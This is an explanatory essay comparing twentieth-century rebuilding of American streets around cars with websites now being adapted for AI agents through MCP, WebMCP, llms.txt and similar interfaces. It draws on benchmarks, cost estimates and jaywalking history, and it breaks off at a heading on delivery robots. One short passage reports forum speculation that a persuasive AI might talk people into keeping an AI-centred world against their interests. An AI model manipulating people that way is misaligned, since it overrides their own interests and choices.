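# Human access when infrastructure is rebuilt for machines, from cars to AI agents

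## What it means to rebuild infrastructure for machines

Infrastructure is the shared equipment through which people reach places and services, such as streets, buildings and now websites and software. Most of it suits human bodies, eyes and hands. When a new machine spreads, builders often change the surroundings to fit it. In the twentieth century many cities, above all in the United States, rebuilt their streets around the car, and getting about without one became slow, dangerous or impossible. Since about 2024 companies have begun adapting websites and software to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, buying or sending messages, usually for a person or a firm. Whether people will lose access to the web as walkers lost access to much of the city depends on what caused the earlier loss and whether the same causes apply to the web.

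Before 1908, Fifth Avenue in New York had a 30-foot sidewalk on each side of a 40-foot roadway, so people on foot had 60 of its 100 feet. The wide sidewalks made it a good place to promenade, according to the Museum of the City of New York. Walkers in American cities of the time also had a claim to the roadway, which they shared with wagons and streetcars. By custom the street had always been free to all, the historian Peter Norton writes in The MIT Press Reader's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. In 1908 New York began cutting seven and a half feet from each sidewalk between 25th and 47th Streets. This widened the roadway to 55 feet, enough for two more lanes of traffic, and the terraces, stoops and gardens in front of the houses had to be removed, as Fried (2009) notes in *Fifth Avenue, 1909*. The New York Times, quoted in Streetsblog NYC (2025), doubted that any local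 improvement had ever caused "so much regret" among the people it most affected. Lost New England's *Fifth Avenue from 33rd Street, New York City* pairs an early photograph of one block with a view from 2016, in which many of the buildings are the same but the sidewalk is visibly narrower.

A second example is a blog post that Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for site owners, published in February 2026. A person who opens the post gets HTML, the code that a browser turns into a page with menus, images and buttons. An AI agent can request the same address with an extra line stating that it prefers markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. Cloudflare's network then fetches the HTML, converts it to markdown and sends that back. The HTML version is 16,180 tokens (the word fragments in which language models take in text), and the markdown version is 3,150.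 Cloudflare advises site owners to start treating agents as "first-class citizens".

Every foot added to the roadway on Fifth Avenue came off a sidewalk, whereas adding a markdown copy of a web page takes nothing away from the page people see, at least at first. Any loss to people would have to come later and less directly, for instance if owners stop maintaining that page because fewer visitors open it.

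### Users, routes and what a person can lose

A machine user is a car, robot or AI agent that a street, building or website is designed to serve. A human route lets a person reach a place or use a service directly, without a machine acting for them. Sidewalks, front doors and web forms are examples. A machine route is meant for machine users. Highways and Cloudflare's markdown copy are examples.

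Changing the routes can affect usability, access and agency for people. Usability is how easily a person can use something, access is whether they can get what it provides at all, and agency is whether they can decide, check and refuse. Fifth Avenue became somewhat less usable for walkers in 1908, but they kept their access because they could still reach every door.

An AI agent that books a flight can improve a traveller's access without making the website easier to use, and it may well reduce the traveller's agency. Many sites ask for the travel date through a pop-up calendar, which some people cannot operate because they have poor sight or an unsteady hand, or because the calendar is bad. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) includes this case. It is the record of a review by the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many of the web's technical standards. An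 agent can enter the date and get such a traveller the ticket. This is delegated access, meaning that the person gets something through a machine or intermediary that acts for them. The calendar is still as hard to use as before. The group also warned in October 2026 that users might not know which actions a site offers to agents unless they ask the agent. A traveller who never learns that the site also sells a refundable fare cannot choose it.

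### How an AI agent uses a service

Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation. The model writes a next step, the program carries it out and reports the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the model ends the attempt. In this sense, a chatbot is an agent if it books a hotel room, but not if it only recommends a hotel.

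An AI agent can use an online service in three ways. It can operate the graphical interface (the screens, buttons and forms that people use) by simulating clicks and typing, which Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* calls "actuation". It can call an API (application programming interface), a structured way for one program to request something from another without a screen. Or it can use an agent interface, which is designed for AI agents and usually includes descriptions in ordinary language of what the service offers.

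Actuation needs no cooperation from the site, but the agent has to work out what is on the page. It may read the page's code, take screenshots, or read the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that the browser builds for screen readers, the software that reads pages aloud to blind people. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* calls all these methods slow and error-prone. Google is promoting agent interfaces as the alternative, but the complaint is common among developers of agents, and these problems are one of the main reasons that such interfaces exist.

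The most widely used of these is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released as open source in November 2024. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes it as the standard method for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The owner of a service runs an MCP server, a program that can list "tools" (functions the model may run), "resources" (data it may read) and "prompts" (ready-made message templates). The agent's software fetches the list, and the model picks a tool. The software then sends a short message with the tool's name and inputs, such as a tool called "search" with the query "otters", and gets data back without needing to open a web page. The protocol's maintainers put downloads of their main developer kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which overstates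 the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires the application that runs the model to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but notes that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. How much a person can check and refuse therefore depends on the application's developers.

llms.txt is a much simpler thing and mainly helps agents find and read information. Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, proposed that site owners publish a text file of that name containing the site's title, a short summary, and links to clean text versions of the pages an agent is likely to need. His reason was that ordinary pages "are built for people" and wrap their information in navigation, advertisements and scripts, which are hard to convert back into clean text. When he revised the proposal in August 2026,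 thousands of sites published such a file, and Google's Lighthouse tool, which audits web pages for developers, had begun checking for one. People can read the file too.

Google and Microsoft are designing WebMCP, which is separate from MCP despite its name. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, lets a web page register tools that an agent can call while the user has the page open. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of expected inputs. Google demonstrates this with two copies of a booking calendar. To book "Tuesday at 2pm" in one copy, the agent has to make sense of about forty page elements. In the other, it chooses among three tools, including "bookSlot", which takes a date, a time, a name and an email address.

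WebMCP is not a web standard. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced a public trial in June 2026, and by August OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products, according to *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026). The WebKit team, which builds the engine of Apple's Safari browser, opposes it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is interested but wants changes. The W3C TAG had not finished its review by late October. It saw value in the proposal but feared a "web for agents", with sites that people could no longer use through the usual input methods.

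### Who compared AI agents with cars

Clémentine Fourrier, an AI researcher, compares large language models (LLMs) to cars in an undated essay, *If LLMs are cars, do we want a "car-centric" internet?* The user is the driver. The car takes people further and faster, but it demands some skill, and people who drive down the street instead of walking lose strength in their legs, by which she means memory and patience with hard thinking. Her more interesting claim is that the web is being rebuilt around LLMs as cities were rebuilt around cars, which also affects people who would rather not drive. She sees search engines giving answers in place of links and small sites becoming harder to find, and she has met people who want the web to be "agentic-first". She presents the essay as musings and measures nothing, so it is better evidence of a worry than of a trend. "Cities for cars were a choice,"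 she writes, citing Denmark, where planners in the 1950s also expected a future of cars but the country later built for bicycles.

Posts on technical forums in April 2026 argued that a persuasive AI might convince people to keep a world arranged around AI, against their own interests. Nobody has shown this happening at the scale of infrastructure, but cars themselves posed no parallel risk, since motor clubs and manufacturers had to make the case for them.

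In May 2026, Axios' *Software needs to evolve to make way for the agents* used cars to argue for building infrastructure for machines, whereas Fourrier had used them as a warning. It compares agents to self-driving cars stuck on roads with stoplights and signs meant for humans, and proposes laying new pathways for them, which Axios thinks is a lot easier than replacing the whole road system. Wade Foster, who runs Zapier, a company that links business programs together, told Axios that he expects agents to become the main users of software, though he does not expect people to stop using it. Aaron Levie of the file-storage company Box, who like Foster sells software and would like agents as customers, wrote that agents would use APIs rather than the user interface.

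George Lee (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Global Institute co-head*, cites highways and suburbs as proof that societies rebuild themselves for a new technology, and compares APIs to the on-ramps and off-ramps of the new system. He applies the argument to buildings too, citing a Walmart in the Dallas area where workers have begun cutting openings in the wall so that staff can load delivery drones straight from the sales floor. Lee expects software and websites for people to survive beside the new infrastructure for some years. He asks whether "human spaces" will eventually become a rounding error, but on balance he welcomes the change.

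In Fourrier's comparison a person drives the car, whereas the self-driving car in Axios needs nobody in it. The comparison is weakest on this point, because a car carries a person who decides where to go, while an agent may itself be the user. A driver still gets out, walks in, looks at the shelves and can leave, so even a shop that nobody could reach on foot kept its door, aisles and price labels. An agent can finish the errand without any person arriving. If most of a shop's customers sent agents, the owner would have much less reason to keep anything a person could use.

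A service may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent is using it. When the W3C TAG met the designers of WebMCP in August 2026, Dominic Farolino of Google said that WebMCP has no way to verify whether a human is in control. Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor other software, reported in the Model Context Protocol release post that agents already make nearly 20 percent of its interactive queries each month.

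Cars cannot climb stairs, so a town that wanted cars had to build for them. An agent can fall back on the buttons and forms that people use, though more slowly and at greater expense. This difference helps people in one respect, because a site owner who builds nothing new does not shut agents out.

Several mechanisms turned the car from an addition to the street into an obstacle for people without one, and each has a possible counterpart in AI agents and robots. Changing the surroundings often cost less than building a car that could cope with them as they were. Rules gave cars priority in space that everyone had shared. Governments built separate routes for cars, and the older routes lost traffic, money and upkeep. Building codes then required new houses and shops to make room for cars whether or not the occupants drove. Heavy car traffic pushed people out of places they were still legally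 allowed to use. People built homes and workplaces where cars could reach them, which made the early choice more expensive to undo each year, a state that economists call lock-in. In some places a person without a car could no longer get to work or buy food. The social critic Ivan Illich called a tool that reshapes its surroundings to that degree a radical monopoly.

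## Why it pays to adapt the world to the machine

An industrial robot has a work envelope, the three-dimensional space within which it can work. Factory engineers lay out parts and tools to fit that space, because moving a bin closer is easier than building a longer, more capable arm. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019) extends the idea to any surroundings in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, where "enveloping" means adapting an environment to what a machine can handle. His standard example is the dishwasher, which a person loads. Its makers built a waterproof box around a few simple motions rather than a robot that stands at the sink and washes plates as a person does.

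Floridi explains why this works by distinguishing two ways a task can be hard. Complexity is the number of steps and the amount of memory a task takes, and difficulty is the skill it requires. Tying a shoe takes few steps but needs nimble fingers. Washing up after a party takes many steps, but almost anyone can do it. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so an engineer gains by trading difficulty for complexity. In 2016 Nike brought out a shoe that tightens itself with a sensor, a motor and a cable, which avoided having to build a robot that can tie laces.

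The more sophisticated a machine's capacities are, "the less enveloping is needed," Floridi writes. He applied this to driverless cars in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). He thought it far more feasible to refit all the signs at an airport to signal to cars by radio than to build a car that recognises every road sign in snow, fog and darkness. He expected driverless shuttles at airports but not a driverless school bus in his village. Waymo's driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers through San Francisco on streets with ordinary signs and lights. He seems to have underestimated the machines, but the taxis fit his trade-off, since more capable cars needed fewer changes to the street.

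In *Enveloping the World* (2013), Floridi applied the idea not only to robots but also to online shopping and financial markets, where all the relevant data are machine-readable and software can act on them in fractions of a second. His *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011) had already warned that technologies might "constrain us to adjust to them", sometimes because nothing else works any longer.

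### Cars on streets that nobody had changed

People bought cars for their speed, but for years they could legally make little use of it in cities. Norton (2007) found in *Street Rivals*, his history of the fight over American streets, that the median state speed limit in cities in 1906 was ten miles per hour. Indiana's was eight, and by 1919 the state had raised it only to ten. Under such limits, cars could legally go only about as fast as earlier traffic, which removed most of the reason to own one. Police could hardly enforce the limits and many drivers went faster, but they shared the streets with walkers, streetcars and children at play.

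Outside the cities, the obstacle to motor vehicles was the ground. In the summer of 1919 the United States Army sent 79 vehicles from Washington to San Francisco, partly to learn whether it could move an army across the continent without railways. Greany, the convoy's statistical officer, reported in *Principal Facts Concerning the First Transcontinental Army Motor Transport Expedition* that it covered 3,251 miles in 62 days, averaging 6.07 miles per hour while running. More than half the distance was dirt road, wheel path, mountain trail, sand or alkali flat. The soldiers were in effect building a road as they went. They dragged trucks through mud by hand, laid tracks of timber, canvas and sagebrush for the wheels, and repaired or rebuilt 88 bridges and culverts. An ordinary car would have done better, because some of the trucks weighed over ten tons.

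Mud and people in city streets slowed cars, and a faster engine did little to help with either. Paving dealt only with the mud. Nearly all of the car's advantage therefore depended on changing its surroundings.

### When a machine route pays for itself

A separate machine route pays when

N × s > F

where N is the number of times machines will use the route before it needs replacing, s is the saving on each use compared with the human route, and F is the fixed cost of building it. For cars, s was large. Ten miles took 100 minutes at the convoy's pace and would take 20 minutes at 30 miles per hour, so each truck on a paved road saved 80 minutes. With enough trucks, even an expensive road was worth laying.

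In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) had AI agents shop at simulated online stores. An agent that clicked through ordinary pages cost 52 cents in model fees per task, compared with 10 cents for an agent that used NLWeb, an interface for asking a site questions in ordinary language. At a saving of 42 cents per task, an interface that cost a hypothetical $21,000 to build would pay for itself after 50,000 tasks. A shop that gets 5,000 visits from agents a year would need ten years to reach that number, by which time the interface would be obsolete, but a large retailer might reach it in a week.

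The sum does not show that the shop pays for the interface while the 42 cents goes to whoever pays for the agent. The shop gains only indirectly, through lighter load on its servers or through orders that would otherwise go to a competitor whose site is easier for agents to use. So an interface that would save money overall can go unbuilt, and a shop that fears losing orders may build one that saves very little. The formula also leaves out the cost of maintaining the human route alongside the new one.

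### The proposal for an agentic web interface

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) argued in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that researchers should stop training agents to cope with pages made for people and design a new kind of interface for them. A screenshot takes little compute to process but omits hidden content, such as the options in a closed menu. The page's code contains nearly everything, including much that the agent doesn't need. APIs avoid this problem but usually offer fewer actions than the pages do, and site owners often limit how frequently a program may call them. An agent with a powerful API key may also bypass password prompts that would have stopped a mistake.

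Lù and colleagues call their alternative an agentic web interface. It would send agents only the information they need and let them request more, such as an image at a chosen resolution. The same high-level actions would work on every site. Agents would queue so that their traffic did not slow the site for people, and a person could pause an agent partway through a task and change its instructions. The proposal is a set of principles, without a prototype. WebMCP, which lets a page list the tools an agent may call, provides part of this interface.

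Their most striking number is that a single task could cost roughly $40. It comes from a short multiplication. The code of a very large page can exceed one million tokens, an agent might need 20 steps, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then cost $2 per million input tokens:

20 steps × 1,000,000 tokens × $2 per 1,000,000 tokens = $40

The $40 estimate is better read as a worst case than as the usual price of browsing, because it assumes that the agent reads the whole code of a very large page at every step, at full price. Few agents work that way. When Steiner and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 itself on searches for a specific product, a whole task took about 149,000 tokens and cost 32 cents, less than a hundredth of the estimate. Their agent read the accessibility tree instead of the full code, and their simulated shops had no extremely large pages.

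Prices have also fallen since then. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $40 becomes about $3 after one year and about 24 cents after two. This is a rough guide, because Epoch AI priced answers to test questions, not browser sessions, and many developers switch to a stronger model instead of keeping the savings.

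In the shop example, a 13-fold fall in model prices cuts the saving from 42 cents to about three cents, so the interface needs 650,000 tasks to pay for itself instead of 50,000. But the cost of building falls too. Lù and colleagues expected coding agents to do much of the work of adding such interfaces, and if that made the job 13 times cheaper, the break-even point would return to 50,000 tasks. Cheaper models also bring more agents, which raises N. The shop therefore can't decide whether to build from falling prices alone.

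### Agents on human screens and on machine interfaces

Agents have become much better at using graphical interfaces. On OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, people completed 72.4 percent of the tasks and the best agent at the time completed under 12.2 percent, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). In July 2026 the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reported that its agent completed 79.5 percent of a revised set of 361 tasks, second to Claude Opus 4.8. That score is only loosely comparable with the human one, because the tasks had changed somewhat and the agent could also use the command line, a window for typing text instructions to the computer. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), an agent solved 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks when it had a command line as well as the screen.

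A fair comparison of routes needs the same tasks and models for each. Steiner and colleagues came close in November 2025. Their four shops held 4,421 real product offers, and the 91 tasks ranged from finding every offer for one processor to completing a checkout. One agent clicked links and filled in forms. A second called the functions that each shop offered through MCP, and a third used NLWeb. The fourth searched an index of text that a crawler had copied from the shops' pages, a method known as retrieval, and called functions to buy. Each agent ran on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

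The browsing agent had the lowest average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with every product missed and every wrong one included. It scored 0.67, against 0.75 for MCP, 0.76 for NLWeb and 0.77 for retrieval. It also took 291 seconds per task, while the others took 50 to 62. It scored lower mainly because of searches for an exact product and tasks that involved adding items to the cart and checking out. On vague requests, such as a compact keyboard suited to working remotely, it scored 0.63, ahead of retrieval and MCP and just behind NLWeb. Retrieval had the best average, and the text in its index came from pages written for people. A shop that lets crawlers in can therefore be easy for agents to search without building anything for them, though the test still gave the retrieval agent special functions for the purchase.

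Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested newer models on 729 office tasks in three business platforms. Most of the team work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the platforms. They compared a web agent that used a browser, a tool agent limited to the functions of a ready-made MCP server, and a terminal agent that wrote its own code to call the platform's API.

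| Model | Web agent: tasks completed | Web agent: cost per task | Terminal agent: tasks completed | Terminal agent: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | $3.29 | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | $3.97 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | $0.43 | 73.5% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | $0.69 | 77.5% | $0.09 |

With three of the four models, the web and terminal agents scored within about a point of each other. The web agent cost two to eight times as much.

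The tool agents were cheap but completed only 33 to 39 percent of tasks. On ServiceNow they had 83 tools and completed fewer than one task in five. One agent, sent to order an iPad, found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing the order. On ERPNext, a platform for running a company's accounts and stock, the server offered seven general tools and the agents completed between 56 and about 69 percent of tasks. The team used these servers unmodified, and a single flexible tool that could make any API call made up most of the shortfall. A machine route can be worse than the human one if its builder did not foresee what users would want to do. The terminal agent failed every task in which an administrator had to act as another user, which took the web agent two clicks. Bechard and colleagues advise platform owners to make anything a user can do on screen possible through the API. They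 do not advise the reverse, that people should be able to do whatever an API allows.

On desktop software the results are mixed. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 applications, with identical starting points and checks. The best screen agent passed 59.1 percent and the best command-line agent 48.2 percent. The command-line score rose to 69.3 percent after the researchers filled gaps in the agent's skill set, but they used the programs that check the answers as a guide, which may have inflated the score. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0 percent of 343 tasks through the screen and 67.2 percent through the command line, but took 622 seconds per task on screen and 141 at the command line. The command line did clearly better on phones in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), where all three command-line agents beat all three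 screen agents, by the widest margins on jobs such as filtering a long list by several conditions. The 45 tasks were chosen to suit the command line, so the results show where it is strong but not how often it is better.

The closest scores between graphical interfaces and APIs come from Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, published in November. They entered an agent in four competitions at a computer vision conference, including navigating a 3D building and marking objects in video. For each, they compared a graphical interface with an API that offered the same operations to the same model. The scores were within four points of each other in every competition, and the graphical interface was ahead in two. This is weaker evidence about the web than it looks, because Aggarwal and Welleck built the screens for an agent to operate, without advertisements,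 pop-ups or badly labelled buttons. They also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs.

### Performance and cost

Improving the car did not make it suitable for footpaths, because it was too wide and endangered pedestrians at any useful speed. An agent can use a page made for people without displacing them, at least while there are few agents, and each new model does so more reliably. The argument that agents need their own interfaces to succeed at all has therefore lost much of its force since 2025. It still holds for work on many items at once, such as totalling or sorting hundreds of records, where one command replaces dozens of clicks, and for exact transactions carried out by weaker models. For other tasks, the completeness of an interface often matters more than its type.

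The cost argument has held up better. Browsing cost two to eight times as much as using the terminal in tests by Bechard and colleagues, and took around five times as long as the machine routes in tests by Steiner and colleagues. A general fall in model prices makes both routes cheaper but does not change the ratio between them. Whether that ratio matters depends on volume. Someone whose agent books one haircut will not notice a saving of 42 cents, but a firm that runs a million such tasks a month would save $420,000 a month. Most of the pressure to build machine routes should therefore come from heavy users and the sites that want their business. That pressure could weaken if agents learn to take in only the relevant part of a page, or if a model that has learned a site once does not need to explore it again. Bechard and colleagues saw something like the second when they let their terminal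 agent keep notes, which cut its cost on ServiceNow by 44 percent.

Even if agents improve, site owners have another reason to build a separate interface for them. An agent that uses a site through the ordinary interface can press any button its user could. Lù and colleagues point out that a separate interface lets the owner allow agents fewer actions than people, which limits what a mistaken or hijacked agent can do.

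Apart from this control, the main reason to build a separate route for agents on the web is the saving, because agents can otherwise use the same pages as people.

### Robots with a human shape

Humanoid robots, like AI agents that use a mouse, work with things designed for people. A robot with legs and hands could in principle use stairs, door handles and kitchen counters as they are. The alternative is enveloping, which means adapting the space to the machine, with lifts, wide aisles and shelves that a simple wheeled robot can reach.

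Floridi was sceptical of humanoid robots. He discusses TEO, a robot of 1.8 metres and about 80 kilograms built at Carlos III University of Madrid, which can climb stairs, open doors and iron a shirt if someone lays it on the board. Its makers expected such robots in people's homes, but Floridi expected box-shaped appliances that take in wrinkled clothes and return them ironed. He notes that cars are becoming driverless through a redesign of the vehicle and its surroundings, rather than through a robot in the driving seat.

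His argument combines two claims that proved separable on the web. One is that machines lack the skill to work as people do, which may not last. Aggarwal and Welleck expect robots to follow the path of computer-use agents, which two years earlier could not click precisely. They trained an ordinary vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to pack gift boxes with two simulated robot arms. It succeeded in 56 percent of attempts, against 59 percent for a model designed for robots. A humanoid in a kitchen is a much harder case, however. It has many more motors, and Aggarwal and Welleck say that writing out a command for each as text would be too slow without a better format. It would also have to react to events such as a falling plate as they happen, whereas a screen usually stays the same until the model acts.

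The other claim is about cost, and it would hold even if humanoids worked perfectly. A dishwasher would probably still be cheaper than a robot at the sink. But a dishwasher does only one job, so a household that wants ten chores done needs ten machines and space for them, while a humanoid's price is spread over all ten. The formula's result also depends on the place. In a warehouse, where machines fetch shelves all day, N is so large that redesigning the whole building pays off, and Floridi cites Amazon's robotic shelves as an example. In a flat or a small shop, the same alterations would take decades to pay off, so a robot that can use the existing door has the advantage. The Walmart near Dallas that is cutting openings in its wall for drones presumably expects to send out many parcels, while a corner shop with three deliveries a day would have someone carry them to the door.

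## How rules gave streets to cars, and who has priority on the sidewalk now

A warehouse owner can clear the floor for robots without asking anyone, but city streets were harder to clear for cars because the courts mostly upheld walkers' customary claim to the roadway. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, not to motorists. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a city rule requiring people to cross at right angles or on crosswalks, as Norton recounts. Making room for fast cars therefore meant changing both the rules and the customs.

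### Who was to blame for the deaths

Traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three in four of the dead in cities were pedestrians. Half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. Most people blamed the drivers. Juries nearly always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt, cities held safety parades with floats that showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to their children. Many Americans saw the car and its driver as tyrants who took away other people's freedom, according to the MIT Press Reader's extract from Norton's *Fighting Traffic*.

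The obvious remedy was to slow cars down. In a 1926 survey of police chiefs, 318 wanted cities to require governors (devices that limit an engine's speed) and 161 did not. In 1923, Cincinnati voted on requiring governors that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles per hour, after some 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the city, signed petitions for the rule. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by seven to one. Norton treats the vote as the moment when the industry, which called itself "motordom", understood that it had to change people's idea of what a street was for.

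A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Pedestrians called reckless motorists "joy riders", and by 1909 drivers were calling pedestrians "jaywalkers" in reply. In 1912 Kansas City became the first American city to arrest jaywalkers, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*. Enforcement was difficult. Judges disliked it, and a Kansas City safety expert reported that women had used their parasols on policemen who tried to keep them out of the roadway.

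Ridicule worked better. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa suit denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone. San Francisco pulled people into mock outdoor courtrooms in 1920, and in 1921 Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking. At a New York safety parade, a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Children learned the lesson at school, where the American Automobile Association was the leader in safety teaching by the late 1920s. In 1925, 1,300 Detroit schoolchildren watched the trial of a twelve-year-old for jaywalking, and a jury of pupils sentenced the child to wash blackboards for a week.

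The industry also set out to change the accident statistics. In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, started sending newspapers blank accident forms. Reporters filled them in, and the Chamber decided who had been at fault and sent the papers its figures along with safety advice. George Graham, who proposed the scheme, said before any forms had come back that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that it had become the fashion to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 uses of the word in 1924, against 119 articles in all the years up to 1922.

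### The Los Angeles code

In 1924, the Los Angeles traffic commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old doctoral student at Harvard, who drafted a traffic ordinance for the city. The commission was a coalition of private groups, mostly from the motor trade, and its president was Studebaker's top salesman in the region. McClintock told the press that the old common-law rule, which gave everyone equal rights in all parts of the roadway, had to give way to modern transportation. His ordinance took effect in January 1925 and required people downtown to keep to the crosswalks and obey the signals. Where there was no signal, a pedestrian could raise a hand to stop oncoming cars.

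The Automobile Club of Southern California had learned from earlier failures and persuaded the city to delay enforcement until people knew the rules. Every radio station in Los Angeles broadcast nightly talks about them for a week. When enforcement began, police mostly blew whistles at offenders, who had to walk back to the curb in front of an amused crowd. Using whistles instead of fines also kept the code away from judges who might have found it unlawful. Within about a year, police were arresting jaywalkers.

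Other cities copied the code. Motor interests promoted its methods with the backing of the US Department of Commerce, which published a Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance in 1928. People still crossed where they liked, but by 1930 most Americans agreed, some grudgingly, that a pedestrian who held up traffic was in the wrong. A few cities have since moved to legalise jaywalking. Kansas City removed it from its code in 2021, and New York's city council voted to legalise it in 2024.

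### How much was the industry's doing

Other historians gave the motor industry a smaller role. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that the public chose cars over mass transit, and John Rae wrote of Americans' love affair with the car. Clay McShane emphasised an alliance between motoring groups and city planners, who wanted to rebuild cities around the car regardless of what most residents preferred. In Hartford, Peter Baldwin found that pedestrians gave up the streets under pressure from traffic regulations and safety measures.

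Some of Norton's own evidence also suggests causes other than the industry. Kansas City made its arrests about a decade before the big publicity campaigns. Police and safety councils had their own reason to teach people to cross at corners, since it was sensible advice. The Cincinnati campaign was well funded, but money alone may not explain a seven-to-one margin. Norton grants that the Los Angeles Times may have favoured cars because its readers did. Britain never made jaywalking a general offence, yet cars took over its streets too.

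The industry's role in the accident forms and the Los Angeles code is well documented. How much its campaign changed where people walked is much less certain, because speed and danger would probably have driven most of them onto the sidewalk anyway. The campaign may have mattered most by shifting blame, since cities had less reason to slow cars once a death was considered the pedestrian's fault.

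### A car that always stops

Pedestrians in Los Angeles did not use their right to stop traffic by raising a hand. The Los Angeles Times explained that none of them believed the cars would stop. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models the same situation at crosswalks as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but would much rather give way than collide. In the illustrative payoffs below, a few seconds' delay is a loss of 1, and a collision is a loss of 1,000 for the walker and 100 for the driver.

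| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Walker crosses** | walker 0, driver −1 | walker −1,000, driver −100 |
| **Walker waits** | walker −1, driver −1 | walker −1, driver 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes. Either the walker crosses and the driver yields, or the walker waits and the driver keeps going. In both cases neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, so the result depends on what each expects of the other. If q is the probability that the driver fails to stop, crossing costs the walker 1,000 × q on average, and waiting always costs 1. Crossing is therefore worthwhile only when

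q < 1/1,000

A pedestrian who thinks that one driver in 500 is drunk or looking at a phone will wait at the curb, even if the law gives her priority and the other 499 would stop. This ordinary chance of a mistake gives human drivers priority even when they mean no harm.

A self-driving car removes most of the pedestrian's chance of being hit. In Millard-Ball's model, pedestrians yield to conventional cars but cross in front of self-driving ones because they know these have no drunk or distracted driver and will obey the law, as he explains in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*. A company could hardly win back priority for its cars, since it would have to build cars that sometimes hit people.

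The walker needs to know what kind of car is coming, a limit that The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports from Millard-Ball's paper. If one human driver in 50 fails to stop and all cars look alike, then q, the chance that a car fails to stop, is (1 − a) × 0.02, where a is the share of cars that drive themselves. This falls below 1/1,000 only when a is above 95 percent. On these numbers, walkers would gain almost nothing until nearly every car drove itself. But people can already recognize Waymo's taxis by the conspicuous sensors on their roofs.

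Millard-Ball thinks the change could favour neighbourhoods built around walking. He also expects it to put self-driving cars at a disadvantage in city traffic, which might slow their spread. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix in gridlock in 2050.

Passengers and taxi companies would bear that delay, and cities would deal with the congestion, so all of them would have a reason to want walkers controlled. A fence along the curb or a fine would do this. In the table, a fine with an average cost of more than 1 makes the walker wait even for a car that is certain to stop. This is an inference from the game, but the Los Angeles police controlled walkers in much the same way for the benefit of human drivers in 1925.

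The previous section argued that more capable machines need fewer changes to their surroundings. Priority is an exception, because pedestrians can more easily delay a car that always sees them and stops than a less capable one. Better engineering therefore makes it harder to settle who goes first.

Andrew Ng's well-known appeal to pedestrians in 2018 was instead about what self-driving cars could handle. Ng, an AI researcher who had led Google Brain, was discussing whether the cars could cope with someone on a pogo stick. He told The Verge that the industry should work with governments to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" rather than build AI to solve that problem. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, replied on his blog that companies had promised an end to traffic deaths, and that Ng was now making the promise depend on everyone else changing their behavior. Ng's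 request was milder than McClintock's, since he thought many teams could already handle a pogo stick in a crosswalk and was worried about one on a highway. Driverless taxis now work on ordinary streets without the public being retrained, which weakens his case. A future request for pedestrians to obey the rules would more likely be about delays to the cars.

### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

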